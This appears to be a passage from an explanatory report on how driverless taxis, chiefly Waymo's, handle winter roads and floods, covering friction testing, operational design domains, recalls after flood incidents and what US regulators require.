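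Testing every change in friction is feasible only in simulation. Twenty friction values give 380 possible changes, and testing each change at ten patch positions, with 300 runs at each position, takes 1.14 million runs. Engineers can then repeat a few cases near the point of failure on a test track with measured friction. If the real car starts to fail at μ = 0.45 when the simulator predicted 0.35, the simulated results are too optimistic, and more simulated runs won't correct them.

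### Waymo's winter programme

Driverless taxis have begun to reach cities with snowy winters. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It started driverless tests in Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Tesla's robotaxis had arrived there by November.

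Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepared for winter roads. Its cars drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Engineers also tested the system on closed courses in extreme cases such as losing traction on ice. They simulate winter driving year-round, including rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

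Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. It combines what the sensors see with what the car "feels", and also uses the behaviour of other road users. When it detects lower traction, it changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares its observations with the rest of the fleet in the city. Some of this evidence about grip is available before the tyres reach the ice, but the first car to cross a fresh patch gets no warning from the fleet.

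Waymo gives no friction values, stopping distances or failure rates in this account, and the winter mileage alone is weak evidence. Even if the cars had covered 50,000 snowy miles without losing control, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one loss of control every 17,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in a day. The company also doesn't report how many of the snowy miles were driverless, or how many involved hard braking on ice. Gentle driving reveals little about grip, so an uneventful mile may have barely tested how the car handles a slippery road.

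Waymo writes that its AI learned from real driving experience but does not mention reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a learned policy, a conventional planner or a simple speed rule slows the cars on ice, or whether these cars have the weaknesses that researchers found in learned policies.

### Seeing in snow and stopping on ice

Public discussion of robotaxis in winter often focuses on the cars' sensors. Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, notes that snow can hide objects and interfere with cameras and other sensors. Experts told Hughes that these problems are not insurmountable but will take more training data and time. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) contrasts Tesla's cars, which rely on cameras alone, with Waymo's, which also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser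 light.

Better sensors help a car detect a pedestrian in a snowstorm, but they don't shorten its stopping distance. If a car travelling at 28 m/s on a road with μ = 0.3 detects the pedestrian at 80 metres, it can't avoid the collision by braking. To stop in time, it would have to have been travelling at no more than 21.7 m/s. A camera can also help by recognising the ice itself, because the car can then slow down earlier.

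A winter test that counts only missed pedestrians can't show whether the car drives at a suitable speed. For each failure, investigators need to know what the car detected, what friction it assumed and how much force its tyres could supply.

### Limiting where and when a car may drive

Operators cannot measure friction everywhere in advance, so they restrict the conditions in which their cars drive. These permitted conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and can specify areas, road types, speeds, times of day and weather. With an ODD, operators check things they can know, such as a forecast, a temperature or a road closure, in place of the unknown μ.

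Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, defines the company's operational design domain in the state. The domain includes all speed limits, times of day, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Waymo can also set tighter limits at particular times or places. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, the system should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over.

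Operators can also act on a forecast. In January 2026, forecasters expected up to an inch of ice around Atlanta, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported a plan to monitor the roads and suspend robotaxi service if necessary. In a region-wide ice storm, suspending service works better than any friction estimator because it keeps the cars off the ice.

Such a rule does not exclude isolated black ice, a thin and almost invisible layer that can form on a single bridge while the rest of the road is dry. Because this ice is not widespread, the car is still allowed to drive. Suppose that 1% of a city's winter approaches are icy, and that suspending service during ice storms avoids 95% of these. The car still meets ice on about 0.05% of approaches, or one in 2,000. On these approaches, the car also has the least reason to slow down, based on the forecast and the surrounding road.

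A fallback such as pulling over also needs grip, so it can't fully protect a car that meets ice. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.1, a car can brake at about 1 m/s² at most, and from 20 m/s it needs about 200 metres to stop. That is harmless on an empty road, but not if the car first detects the ice while braking for an obstacle. A narrower operational design domain (ODD) reduces how often a car meets ice, but the car still needs a speed margin wherever ice is possible.

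### Official records of floods

The best-documented weather failures of Waymo's cars involve water. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood in San Antonio swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

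The car had detected the water, but its software wrongly decided to continue. Once the car was in deep water, it also had a grip problem that no value of μ describes. A tyre's maximum force is μFz, where Fz is the load on the tyre. Rising water lifts the car and reduces Fz, so a floating car has no grip, whatever the road surface. If the body keeps the water out and has a floor area of 8 m², every 10 centimetres of water above the floor adds about 7,800 newtons of lift, more than a third of the weight of a 2,200 kg car.

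Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still developing a final remedy as of the May 2026 report.

A month after the incident, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. A restriction that depends on warnings can't protect a car from a hazard that arrives before the warning, and the same problem would occur on a bridge that freezes earlier than forecast. Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

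Flooding was still a problem in the autumn. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company stopped service across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

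Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a pause is the right short-term response. Smith argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Operators that suspend service also lose more days as they move to colder cities. An operator that stops whenever roads are icy loses 4% of its days in a city with two icy weeks a year and 25% in a city with three icy months.

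None of these incidents was a skid on ice. That is weak evidence of good grip, because most of the cities where Waymo operated last winter were warm. Crash records can also miss skids. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one official record, describes a Waymo car that was damaged in standing water. The company reported the crash because the car needed a tow. A car that slides across an empty junction and recovers would probably leave no record, even though the slide reveals the same error about friction.

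Other recalls have nothing to do with the road surface. At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they made errors at closed freeway lanes and in responding to police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### What US authorities ask for

In California, an operator describes its own ODD and the Department of Motor Vehicles approves it. The state's legal definition, which Waymo quotes in its filing, lists weather among the conditions an ODD can cover but sets no minimum friction. The approved text contains no friction value, temperature or snow depth, and does not define "widespread" numerically. Two operators could therefore accept the same restriction and stop their cars at very different points in the same snowfall.

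The San Antonio incident led to a recall, but the recall report lists no federal safety standard that the vehicles breached. Waymo instead reported a safety defect, which NHTSA (2026) said could cause a loss of vehicle control. A recall can correct a known fault across a whole fleet within hours, as the interim remedy did. But someone must first recognise the fault, which for black ice may not happen until a vehicle crashes.

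A friction sweep would let regulators ask for more specific evidence before deployment. An operator could state, for example, that its car passes every test at a constant μ of 0.25 or more and can handle icy patches up to 5 metres long. An independent laboratory could check both claims on a test track without access to the software or its training method. The operator would then have to explain how its ODD keeps the car off roads where μ is below 0.25, and what the car does when it encounters one anyway.
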